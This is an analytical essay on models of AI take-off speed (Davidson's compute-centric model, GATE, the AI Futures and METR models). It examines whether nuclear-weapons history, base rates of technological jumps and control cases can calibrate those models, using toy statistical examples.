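In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) built a model, and later models have borrowed its approach. He defines take-off slightly differently from most writers, as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. His model tracks "effective compute", the number of computations used to train the largest AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The length of take-off is roughly the gap in effective compute between those two levels of AI, divided by the speed at which effective compute grows.

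The distance, called the "effective FLOP gap", is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all of the work than AI that can do 20% of it. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, or four powers of ten, but he finds anything from one to eight powers of ten plausible. One of his estimates compares two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, so the gap would be about five powers of ten. Another estimate uses human brain size. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points, and extrapolating this to a brain ten times as large suggests a gap of about two powers of ten. Davidson says that evidence only weakly informs his choice.

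More data is available on the speed. Davidson estimated the returns to research from past spending and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research had produced roughly five doublings in computation per dollar. For software, he estimated about 1.25 doublings, from much less reliable data.

In his model, Davidson expects investment to grow faster once companies and governments "wake up" to the value of AI. He based the new growth rates partly on wartime munitions production and on American defence and space research after the Second World War, and chose 17% a year for chip research.

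The Manhattan Project could provide another growth rate, but a modeller would first have to decide whether to copy its growth in spending or its peak share of GDP. American spending on the bomb grew more than a hundredfold from one three-year period to the next, while at 17% a year it would have less than doubled. Chip research cost just under $100 billion a year when Davidson wrote, so a hundredfold increase would take it to almost $10 trillion, about a tenth of world output. Matching the project's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, would take it to about $400 billion, roughly one twenty-fifth as much.

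Davidson's model gives a take-off of about five years with his best guesses for the parameters. When he drew the parameters at random from his ranges many times, half of the take-offs took less than 2.9 years, a tenth took less than 0.8 and a tenth took more than 12.5. In the model, AI improves continuously as software research increases. To allow for jumps and other things the model leaves out, he widened the range by eye to 0.3 to 20 years, again leaving out a tenth at each end.

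Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a similar model of AI with a model of the world economy. Some of its economic parameters rest on a lot of evidence. For example, the one for how willing households are to shift consumption between years draws on a review of 2,735 published estimates. The AI parameters are much less certain. Software might eventually become anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times as efficient as in 2025. The estimate of how much extra researchers speed up chip development comes from Stockfish, a chess program, because it had by far the best data. Whether automation is abrupt or gradual depends mainly on the FLOP gap, which users can set. Epoch AI concludes that there is "very limited empirical evidence" for many of the key parameters.

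*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, first estimates when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding. It does this by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. It then models how AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Only some of the parameters are based on data, and the group calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

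Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in only about three months, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures model's 33 parameters to eight. In the simpler model, software efficiency *S* grows each year by

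(*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β),

where *L* is the number of human researchers, *f* is the share of their tasks that AI can do, and *C* is the amount of computing power. As *f* rises, people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra researchers and computers help, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Every run of this model starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year, so every run fits the present. The runs diverge later mainly because of β and the speed at which better AI turns into more automation. Under METR's range for that speed, raising the automated share from 50% to 73% could require anything from a 4.5-fold to a 67-fold increase in effective compute. If only the number of researchers increases, the ranges for α and β imply returns to software research (*r*) between 0.1 and 1.2, which spans the threshold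 for accelerating progress.

| Model | What data help to set | What rests mostly on judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | Returns to chip and software research | Effective FLOP gap |
| *GATE* | Standard economic quantities, present growth in chip efficiency | FLOP gap, limits to software efficiency |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Trend in METR's time horizons | Time horizon at which AI can do all coding, shape of the trend |
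| METR | Present growth in computing power and software efficiency | Speed of automation, how fast improvements get harder |

New data on AI can correct some of these models. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and software both improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating his model for this moves its date for AI that can do all cognitive work from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. But such data come from before take-off, when the main feedback was still weak. METR would like to test its own model on earlier years but thinks this is probably not feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. That is a good reason to look for evidence in other technologies, including nuclear weapons.

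### Toy example: the chance of a very large jump

Davidson adjusted for jumps by eye. A modeller might try to improve on this by fitting a probability distribution to the sizes of the nuclear jumps. The following example shows how much one could learn this way. Each jump's size is given as a power of ten, so a hundredfold improvement is 2 and a thousandfold improvement is 3.

- **Atomic bomb.** It released about 2,430 times as much energy per kilogram as the best chemical explosive, which is 3.4 powers of ten.
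- **Hydrogen bomb.** The Bravo device of 1954 released about 310 times as much energy per kilogram as the Nagasaki bomb, which is 2.5.
- **Intercontinental missile.** It could carry a weapon across the Atlantic about 35 times as fast as the best aircraft in AI Impacts' records, which is 1.5.

The average is 2.47 and the standard deviation is 0.95. The modeller wants to know the chance that the next jump will exceed five powers of ten. A jump that large in AI's effective compute would more than cross Davidson's best-guess gap.

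An exponential distribution, in which small jumps are common and larger ones become steadily rarer, needs only the average. It gives

e^(−5 / 2.47) = 13%.

A normal distribution, or bell curve, uses the average and the spread. Five is 2.67 standard deviations above the average, so the chance of exceeding it is 0.4%. The same three jumps therefore give a chance of one in eight or one in 260, depending on which curve the modeller picked.

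The choice of data also affects the answer. The figure for the hydrogen bomb is the least certain, because it depends on which weapons are compared. Bravo was only about 11 times as effective as the best American fission bomb of 1952, but Grace puts the best explosive of 1960 at 5 million times as effective as TNT, or about 1,100 times as effective as the bomb of 1945.

| Comparison used for the hydrogen bomb | Powers of ten | Chance of a jump above 5, exponential | Chance of a jump above 5, normal |
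| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bravo and the best fission bomb of 1952 | 1.0 | 8% | 0.8% |
| Bravo and the Nagasaki bomb | 2.5 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Best weapon of 1960 and the Nagasaki bomb | 3.0 | 15% | 0.9% |

These comparisons change each estimate by a factor of about two, much less than the choice of curve does.

The three jumps do little to help the modeller choose between the curves. They are about eight times as probable under the fitted normal distribution as under the exponential, but this is mostly because the exponential predicts many small jumps, which a list of famous jumps leaves out. If the exponential starts at one power of ten instead of zero, it fits almost as well as the normal distribution. It then gives a 6.5% chance of a jump above five powers of ten, still 17 times the chance under the normal distribution.

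A closer fit can also make predictions worse. Suppose the modeller plots the three jumps against their dates, 1945, 1954 and 1957, and draws a parabola through them. A parabola has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through any three points with different dates. This one implies that an advance in 1965 would have made weapons about 750 times worse. The modeller has overfitted the data, so the curve reproduces the accidents of these cases along with any general pattern. A take-off model with 33 parameters, fitted to a handful of nuclear cases, could easily do the same, and its error would be harder to notice than the parabola's.

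### Toy example: one delay with several explanations

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. Suppose that a simple equation describes this delay:

delay = (work / effort) × (1 − share of time saved by spying).

The task took the Soviets 49 months. At the same level of effort but without spying, it would have taken 49 months if spying saved nothing, or 73 if spying saved a third of the time. These explanations fit the date equally well, as do many others.

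| Share of time saved by spying | Delay with spies | Delay without spies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49 months | 49 months |
| One-fifth | 49 months | 61 months |
| One-third | 49 months | 73 months |
| Half | 49 months | 98 months |

A policymaker estimating how long a similar rival without spies would take could get four, six or eight years, depending on the row. Dating the Soviet test more precisely would not narrow this range, because every row already matches the date.

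Keith Beven, a British hydrologist, popularised the term "equifinality" for this problem. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (2006), he argues that many combinations of parameters, and even different models, can reproduce the measured behaviour of a river catchment about equally well. Reporting only the best-fitting combination hides this, since the next best may fit almost as well and give a different forecast.

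The equation has another ambiguity. The delay depends only on the ratio of work to effort, so a large task with a large effort gives the same delay as a small task with a small effort. Data on more countries would not necessarily help. Britain, France and China would add three more delays, but each had its own level of effort and its own access to foreign knowledge. Even if the task was the same for every country, the modeller would have only four delays to work out nine unknowns.

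Real take-off models have the same difficulty. In *GATE*, the growth rate of chip efficiency is

θ × (research spending)^λ / (present efficiency)^φ.

Epoch AI takes λ and φ from other evidence, then sets θ so that the equation gives the observed growth rate of 27.5% a year. It could do this for any λ and φ, so the observed growth rate can't show which values are right. But λ matters a great deal for take-off, because doubling research spending would increase the growth rate by 4% at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for λ and by 100% at the top.

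*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can prove a model of an open natural system true by matching it to observations, because another model might fit them equally well and errors within one model might cancel out. Successful predictions give the model some support, and more if they are varied.

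### When the equation itself is wrong

So far we have assumed that the equation is right and only its parameters are uncertain. But Soviet scientists may have been able to design the bomb while miners collected uranium, in which case the delay depended on whichever took longer. Suppose that collecting the uranium took 49 months, and that spies cut the design work from 45 months to 30. The Soviet Union would then have tested its bomb after 49 months with or without spies.

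The simple equation can fit this history if the share saved by spying is set to zero. It would then wrongly predict that the same spies could never help anyone. A rival with plenty of uranium and the same spies would need only 30 months. The equation's structure causes this error, so choosing its parameters more carefully can't remove it.

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a way to allow for such errors in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). In simplified form, they write

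observation = model output + model discrepancy + measurement error.

The model discrepancy is the amount by which the model would be wrong even with the best possible parameters. If the toy equation with its best parameters gave a Soviet delay of 60 months, the discrepancy would be minus 11 months, because the actual delay was 49. Including the discrepancy stops the modeller from forcing the parameters to explain everything, and it makes forecasts less confident.

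From a single observed delay, however, the modeller can't distinguish a model that predicts 60 months with a discrepancy of minus 11 from one that predicts 49 with no discrepancy. To do that, the modeller needs many observations or good independent knowledge of how the model is likely to fail. A correction learned from the Soviet bomb might not apply to France, let alone to an AI company.

Structural errors have greatly affected AI forecasts. In April 2025, the group behind the AI Futures model published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, along with an earlier forecasting model. With one set of parameters, the AI Futures model predicts that AI will surpass the best human coders in December 2031, five years later than the earlier model predicted. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the change roughly as follows.

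| Reason for the later date | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Smaller effect of AI on its own development before it surpasses the best coders | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |
| Other updated parameters | 1 year |

The old model assumed, without the group noticing, that software improvements don't get harder to find as researchers make more of them. It also had a programming error in how it estimated the speed-up from AI between the present and the arrival of superhuman coders. The group said that improvements to its modelling changed its forecast more than new data on AI had.

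*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added the time that companies need to retrain AI models before they can benefit from better algorithms. This made take-off somewhat slower and very fast take-offs less likely. The group acknowledges that there may be similar things it hasn't thought of.

Sometimes a single parameter reflects a disagreement about the model's form. In the AI Futures model, one parameter determines whether each doubling of METR's time horizon becomes easier than the last. According to METR, changing it could move the forecast date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR doubts that anyone can determine this parameter precisely from time horizons, because the measure is too poorly defined. As with the nuclear jumps, the forecast depends heavily on which curve one extends beyond the data.

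Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes over how to model take-off matter more, for now, than evidence about parameter values. If he is right, fitting parameters to nuclear history would help with the less important problem. Nuclear cases would be more useful for suggesting what a model might have left out, such as a shortage of uranium or its equivalent in AI.

### How reactor calculations differ

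Physicists can predict whether a nuclear reactor will sustain a chain reaction far more reliably than anyone can predict take-off, partly because they can check their calculations against many experiments. *AI can help scientists get the nuclear data they need* (Hutterer, 2025) describes this work at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers combine measurements and nuclear theory into "libraries", large sets of data on how atomic nuclei behave. They then test the libraries with criticality experiments, in which they bring nuclear material to the point where a chain reaction just sustains itself.

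Even with this much testing, errors can stay hidden. Researchers have adjusted some data by hand to match particular experiments, and an adjustment that improves the match with one experiment can make the data wrong for another. Hutterer quotes a nuclear engineer as saying that two data libraries can produce the same result for one problem and different results for the next.

Errors that cancel can produce this result. Suppose each fission releases 2.5 neutrons and 40% of them cause another fission, so the multiplication factor, *k*, is 1. If a library's value for neutrons per fission is 1% too high and the share calculated from its data is 1% too low, the calculated *k* is still almost exactly 1. Suppose also that the share is too low because the calculation lets too many neutrons escape. Few neutrons escape from a much larger reactor, so this error nearly disappears there and the calculated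 *k* is almost 1% too high. That error is larger than the 0.65% of neutrons whose delay makes reactors slow enough to control.

In a project called EUCLID, Los Alamos looked for hidden errors in nuclear data. The team used machine learning to find which data were most likely to be causing errors, and chose data on plutonium. It then used AI to design an experiment to expose the errors, and ran it in early 2023. The team arranged the material in two ways, one to let as many neutrons escape as possible and the other to let out as few as possible. The new measurements reduced the errors significantly, but also showed that the existing data overestimated one quantity by more than 10%.

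A modeller who suspects that two errors cancel in a simulation of the Manhattan Project in 1945 can't check by rerunning the project with twice as much uranium and half as many physicists. The modeller also has to assume that whatever governed the Soviet bomb programme governs the cases they want to predict, whereas the laws that govern neutrons are the same in every reactor.

### What would narrow the range?

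A modeller can require one model to match several kinds of evidence at once. For example, the Soviet toy equation could also be made to match the 32 months between the first Soviet reactor and the first Soviet test. This would rule out some explanations, but it wouldn't settle how much time spying saved, because the stolen plans helped during those months too.

The AI Futures Project now does something similar. It estimates the date of fully automated coding from METR's time horizons, from AI companies' revenue and from "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo finds it striking that the three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the parameters for all three, and the group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results while choosing.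 The agreement also covers only the date when AI will do all the coding. How fast AI improves after that depends on other parameters, which the three methods don't test.

Measuring a parameter separately is often better than inferring it from the final result. For example, the usual estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years would put the delay without spies at 61 to 73 months. That rules out the top and bottom rows of the earlier table, although the estimate is hard to check.

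Researchers can still make the measurements for AI. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes coders twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that coding will be fully automated when coders are 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold speed-up in an April 2026 survey, but a METR trial measured 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR considers its result too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part.

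| Present speed of coders with AI | Months until coding is fully automated |
| --- | --- |
| 1.04 times (bottom of METR's trial) | 44 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 21 |
| 4 times (Anthropic survey) | 13 |

A good trial of current AI models could therefore narrow the forecast by years. No study of the 1940s could do that.

A third remedy is to use wide priors. A prior is the probability that a modeller gives each possible value of a parameter before seeing the data. In the example of the three jumps, both calculations treated the average as known exactly, and the one using the normal distribution also treated the spread that way. With standard priors that assume very little about either, the chance of a jump above five powers of ten rises from 0.4% to 7% for the normal distribution, and from 13% to 21% for the exponential. The second estimate is then three times the first instead of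 34 times, so most of the apparent disagreement came from too much confidence in numbers based on three cases.

But the answer then depends heavily on the priors. Davidson's model allows take-offs of both less than a year and more than a decade, in large part because his range for the FLOP gap is wide. Priors also have to be consistent with each other. If all cognitive work needs only 100 times more effective compute than AI already uses, the gap can't be 10,000 times. Excluding such combinations lowered Davidson's median gap from about 4 powers of ten to 3.3 and shortened the median take-off by about a year.

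Finally, modellers can report every set of parameters that fits, as Beven recommends. They run the model with many combinations, discard those that miss the data by more than an agreed amount, and show the forecasts from the rest. For the Soviet delay, this would produce every explanation in the table instead of one.

This is much harder for a large model. Trying three values of each parameter takes 6,561 runs with METR's eight parameters, but about 5.6 quadrillion with the 33 in the AI Futures model. Modellers therefore have to sample combinations at random and may miss some that fit. The method also covers only the equations they thought to write down, so even a complete list of parameter values for the simple Soviet equation would leave out the possibility that uranium was the bottleneck.

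A modeller can also skip fitting and use the model only to explore assumptions. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, do this to study whether AI will make secret nuclear programmes harder to detect. They give the world's ability to detect such programmes a starting value of 50 and states' ability to hide them a starting value of 20, to reflect a general view that detection has the advantage. Hiding then improves along a smooth curve and detection in occasional steps, and they compare the results at different rates. They say the model is "not intended as a predictive tool". Its values have no units, so its results can show how faster progress in hiding would change the balance, but not the year in which a state could expect to build a bomb unseen.

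## Are the nuclear cases a fair and sufficient sample?

People study the atomic bomb because it was sudden, so its history can't show how often technologies jump. Wider searches suggest that clear jumps of more than a century's progress are uncommon but not extremely rare. The nuclear weapons also depended on one another so heavily that together they may provide little more evidence than a single case. A fair test of a model needs other cases, including some without a jump.

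### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans and syphilis deaths, to find out how common large jumps are. It found 88 jumps that each equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Because the earlier data were often sparse, the researchers considered only 20 of these to be clear breaks with an established trend. Ten events caused the 14 largest, which each equaled more than a century of progress.

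The atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile are two of the ten. Grace lists the others:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, the first colossal stone building in Egypt
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War that fired shells 25 miles high
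- a superconductor (a material that carries electricity without resistance) discovered in 1987, which worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

AI Impacts calculates several rates from these data.

| Question | Answer for clear jumps of over a century |
| --- | --- |
| How many trends contain at least one? | 32% |
| How many does an average trend have per year? | 0.001, or about 0.1% a year |
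| How many new data points are jumps of this kind? | 1.4% |
| How much of all progress came from them? | 14% |

The choice of rate can change a forecast about AI a hundredfold. The 32% covers all the years the researchers examined, which for some trends means thousands, so it isn't the chance of a jump in the next decade. At 0.1% a year, that chance is about 1%. A modeller who used the 1.4% rate per record and expected AI to set ten records a year would get a 13% chance of a jump in a single year. Neither calculation is clearly right. The yearly rate doesn't account for how active a field is. When records are frequent, a large gain has less time to build up between them, which the rate per record doesn't reflect.

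AI Impacts also pools the years of all its trends to get a rate of about 0.02% a year, but warns that thousands of early years with poor data strongly affect this figure.

All these rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound. But it examined some trends for only a short period and may have missed earlier or later jumps.

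A more serious problem for AI is that jumps are measured in years of progress. Forethought's 2025 estimates imply that more computing power and more efficient training together multiplied effective compute by about 13.5 a year. Davidson's best guess is that AI that can do all cognitive work would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do a fifth of it. At the Forethought rate, that gap is only about 3.5 years of progress, so a single new system that crossed all of it would not count as even a moderate discontinuity in effective compute. A century of progress at the same rate would be a factor of about 10^113, which no computer could provide. The frequency of jumps equal to over a century of progress is therefore a poor guide to the jumps that matter for take-off.

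### A count of fifty technologies

Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, assessed 50 technologies that he had not selected for being sudden. He took them from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors probably weren't thinking about discontinuities. After reading briefly about each one, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big" (24% of the 50 technologies), including those in nuclear weapons, aviation, printing and transistors. He guessed that a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would reduce the rate to 8%.

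His yearly rate depends heavily on the start date used for each technology. If we count from the first mention of each technology, the first big discontinuity took 1,055 years on average, or about 0.1% a year. If we leave out printing and count from 1750, or from the technology's start if that was later, the average falls to 88 years, or about 1% a year. These averages include only technologies that had a big discontinuity, so they don't apply to a technology that may never have one.

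Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of a large, clear discontinuity, at about 2% a year if AI is that kind of technology. He said he had not made the adjustment in a principled way and might change the numbers substantially after more thought.

An AI Impacts researcher replied that the two studies measured different stages of selection. AI Impacts started with suggested technologies, dropped the weak candidates after a brief look, and did its calculations on the rest. Its 32% is the share of strong candidates that passed. Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that would become strong candidates. Multiplying the two gives about 8%, the same as Sempere's adjusted estimate.

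The researcher suspected that 8% was still too high for an average technology, because some entries on Sempere's list, such as robotics, are broad fields. A broad field contains many technologies, so it is likely to include a jump even if jumps are rare. The rate for AI then depends on whether we treat it as one technology or as a broad field. The researcher found the second view plausible, but pointed out that many jumps within AI would not matter for safety. For example, a sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer is much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

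Sempere checked the point about broad fields by dividing his list into broad and narrow entries. Big discontinuities appeared in 24% of each group, but there were only 12 discontinuities in total, so this is weak evidence that breadth makes no difference.

### How Google DeepMind uses the rate

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues assume that AI will not jump far ahead while computing power, data and research effort grow gradually, and they use AI Impacts' work to support this. They argue that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are trying hard to improve the same thing. Such work divides into many smaller problems. If all of them need solving, a breakthrough on one still leaves progress limited by the others. If progress on one can replace progress on another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so a jump in one changes it less. Researchers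 also tend to find the easiest improvements first.

AI Impacts' data give this argument some support. Large jumps, including doubtful ones, appeared in 11 of the 16 trends for product features, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring a product's whole purpose. AI Impacts also tracked two measures of AI progress: the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012. Neither contained a jump of more than ten years' progress, although the 2012 contest result could be compared with only two earlier years.

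But AI Impacts measures progress against time, while Google DeepMind's assumption is about progress against computing power, data and research effort. The rate is therefore too high for this purpose, because it would include a jump caused by a sudden surge of spending, which wouldn't contradict the assumption. The rate is also too low in another way. The plan depends on AI not going from completely unable to do a dangerous task to reliably able in one step, and a jump of much less than a century could be enough for that.

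Shah and colleagues also make an exception for a radical change in how people build AI, where the historical rate may not apply. They don't claim that their plan would survive such a change, and say they would have to fundamentally reconsider it. The atomic bomb came from a similarly radical change in how people built bombs.

Their more direct evidence comes from AI itself. In one study they cite, researchers predicted scores on broad tests after a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. This is better evidence about present methods than the history of bridges and steamships, but errors that large mean some results could still be unexpected and harmful.

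### Cases where a model should predict no jump

A model that predicts a jump for every technology would be right about the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile. To show that it is wrong, a modeller needs controls, which are cases that resemble the bomb in important ways but involved no jump.

| Control | What it shares with the bomb | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | Fission, a critical mass, heavy government funding | No sudden fall in the price of electricity; reactors now supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity |
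| Controlled fusion | Nuclear energy, a physical threshold, decades of government funding | No commercial power station |
| Particle accelerators | Nuclear physicists and their laboratories | No jump of more than ten years in any of AI Impacts' three measures |
| Penicillin | A wartime production programme | No jump of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis |

Nuclear power is the best control because it uses the same reaction as the bomb. A kilogram of uranium can release about three million times as much energy as a kilogram of coal, so reactors were also a huge jump in energy per kilogram of fuel. But fuel is only part of the cost of electricity. If it made up half the cost of electricity from coal, free fuel would at most halve the price, and a nuclear plant costs more to build than a coal plant. A model should therefore predict a jump in the explosive power a bomber can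 carry, but no similar drop in the price of electricity.

Fusion is a test of the four features that Grace suggests as possible reasons for the bomb's jump. It draws on a new source of energy, has a physical threshold and has received large investments, yet more than seventy years after the first hydrogen bomb it powers no homes. In December 2022, scientists at the National Ignition Facility obtained about 3.2 megajoules from a fusion experiment after delivering about 2.1 with lasers. This crossed a threshold that physicists had pursued for decades, but the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was nowhere near a useful power source. A model that treats Grace's features as sufficient for a jump would have predicted cheap fusion power long ago.

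New physics alone is also a poor predictor of sudden jumps. Grace notes that the bomb and the 1987 superconductor both followed major changes in basic science. But she counts about 70 discoveries of similar importance in the twentieth century, based on a quick look at one list, and only the two behind the bomb and the superconductor led to jumps in her collection. Many of the others, though, probably gave people no new ability straight away.

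These controls have a selection problem of their own, because everyone already knows they were slow. Adding slow cases until a model looks good is no better than studying only the bomb. It would be fairer to choose cases by a rule that ignores their outcomes, such as taking every large American research programme that began between 1940 and 1955.

A real forecast made before the outcome is even better, and the energy models of the early 1980s provide one. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna, spent seven years studying the world's future energy supply. About 140 scientists took part, and in 1981 they published two detailed scenarios to 2030, one with high economic growth and one with low. SciTechDaily contrasts the model's projection of a large rise in nuclear power with the world's continuing reliance on fossil fuels.

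*A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983) reports that one of the IIASA study's conclusions implied building a nuclear plant every few days for fifty years. At one every four days, that would be about 4,600 plants. The world now has about 440 working reactors.

Keepin went to the institute to study its models and found that their final figures were nearly the same as the assumptions the researchers had entered. *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984) describes several main results as "effectively prescribed" by the input data. A modeller of take-off could make the same mistake by entering a large energy gap, or its AI equivalent, and then treating the resulting jump as a discovery.

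The model also turned small differences in cost into large differences in what the world would build, because it calculated the cheapest mix of energy sources within certain limits. Much of the nuclear growth came from breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. According to Keepin, their large share resulted from a 2% cost advantage that began 25 years into the future.

Nobody can predict costs to within 2% that far ahead. Suppose breeder power is estimated to cost 98 and its rival 100, with a typical error of 20 in either direction on each estimate. Breeder power would turn out cheaper only about 53% of the time, but a model that used just the central estimates would select it every time. A sudden change in a simulation can therefore come from the model's selection rule, even if nothing in the real world would change suddenly.

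The institute said that the scenarios weren't predictions, and defenders of the study objected that Keepin had judged only its quantitative part. But the study's leaders drew firm conclusions from those numbers. In *Need for Nuclear Power Worldwide*, Hafele used the two scenarios to argue that the world would need every available energy source, including expensive ones.

*Unpacking the modeling process for energy policy making* (Lo Piano, Lőrincz and colleagues, 2024) re-examines the case as an example of how modelling can make one policy look more certain than it is and close off the alternatives. It recommends "sensitivity auditing", which examines a model's assumptions and framing as well as its numbers. It also reports that energy modellers have rarely checked old forecasts against what happened, and have typically overlooked public acceptance and regulatory delays. Both affected nuclear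 power, especially after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. A model of take-off that included only research and computing power would leave out similar obstacles.

### How many independent cases are there?

The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the intercontinental missile were not separate experiments, because all three came from the Second World War or the rivalry that followed it. Los Alamos designed both the atomic bombs of 1945 and the first hydrogen bombs. John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, later led the committee that urged the Air Force to speed up its missile programme. Lighter hydrogen warheads made the American missile practical, and Soviet engineers made the R-7 so large because they expected it to carry a heavy hydrogen warhead. Without the war, all three weapons would probably have come later.

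Statisticians can express the effect of such links as an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would fix an average equally well. For *n* cases in which every pair has the same correlation ρ, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ).

A correlation of 0 means the cases are unrelated, and 1 means each one repeats the others. Three cases with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 1.25 independent cases.

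| Correlation | Three cases | Ten cases | Any number of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | at most 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | at most 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.4 | at most 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | at most 1.1 |

Adding more cases from the same family soon stops helping. If the correlation is 0.7, a modeller could add the British, French and Chinese bombs, every later missile and the nuclear submarine, and still have less information than two unrelated technologies would provide.

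The correlation also affects the earlier toy example, in which the three weapons had an average jump of 2.47 powers of ten and a standard deviation of 0.95. If the cases are independent, the standard error of the average (its typical error) is 0.95 / √3, or 0.55, which is a factor of about 3.5 in either direction. Correlation makes the average less certain, and because correlated cases resemble one another, their spread understates how much jumps vary in general. Allowing for both effects at a correlation of 0.7 raises the standard error to 1.55, or a factor of about 35 in either direction.

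Nobody has measured the real correlation, and three cases are far too few to estimate it, so the value of 0.7 is only an illustration. The correlation could also differ between questions. The timing of the three weapons depended heavily on the same war and the same governments, while the size of the missile's jump in speed depended on the width of the Atlantic and had little to do with nuclear physics. A modeller could reasonably treat the cases as closely related when studying dates and as more independent when studying the size of jumps.

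AI Impacts' ten events aren't fully independent either. Four of them concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, where gradual progress can appear all at once when something first gets across. Another of the ten, the *Great Eastern*, laid the second telegraph cable. Grace thinks it implausible that one of these two jumps caused the other, but suggests that the period may have been unusually favourable to ambitious individuals with expensive projects. The fourteen large, clear jumps also include the Pyramid of Djoser three times, because it broke three different height records.

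### What may not carry over to AI

Even a large set of independent nuclear cases could mislead a forecaster if nuclear weapons depended on conditions that don't hold for AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses historical analogies mainly to suggest patterns to look for, without assuming that AI will follow any earlier technology exactly. A modeller who uses nuclear history for more than that should ask how each difference between nuclear weapons and AI would distort the forecast.

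| Nuclear weapons | AI | Likely error if the model ignores the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy | No known equivalent | Jumps in performance that are too large |
| Scarce uranium and slow production | Trained models are easy to copy, though chips are scarce | A leader that gains power too slowly and rivals that take too long to catch up |
| State secrecy | Companies release products and publish test results | Too much surprise |
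| One wartime buyer | Many customers, who pay for partial solutions | Too few intermediate versions, so progress looks too abrupt |
| Weapons that cannot design their successors | AI that may do AI research | Progress that is too slow after the breakthrough |

The energy gap between nuclear and chemical explosives is probably the largest source of error. But if AI researchers find a method that far ahead of present ones, removing the gap from the model would make its forecasts too gradual. A modeller could run the simulation with and without such a gap, but couldn't estimate from nuclear history how likely one is.

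Leaving scarcity out of the model would be as wrong as copying it exactly from the nuclear case, because a rival without chips would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union without uranium.

Secrecy made the bomb a surprise to the public in August 1945. Someone following AI can use each new system and see its test results, which should make a sudden advance less surprising. But a company can use a system internally before announcing it, so the nuclear record may be a reasonable guide for a short period before a release. Secrecy also delayed the public's reaction until the bomb existed. Jedlička argues that people will respond to advanced AI before it arrives, through political movements and conflicts over its use, and that their response could slow or redirect it. The Manhattan Project provides almost no evidence about this, so a model based on it would probably underestimate opposition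 and regulation. Nuclear power, which faced large protests, is a better guide.

The American government was the bomb's only customer. According to Jedlička, a handful of large companies control leading AI research with backing from investors and government agencies, though the Chinese state also spends heavily on AI, partly for military purposes. If a government took over AI development for military reasons, some of the conditions of 1942 would return, and nuclear history would be more relevant.

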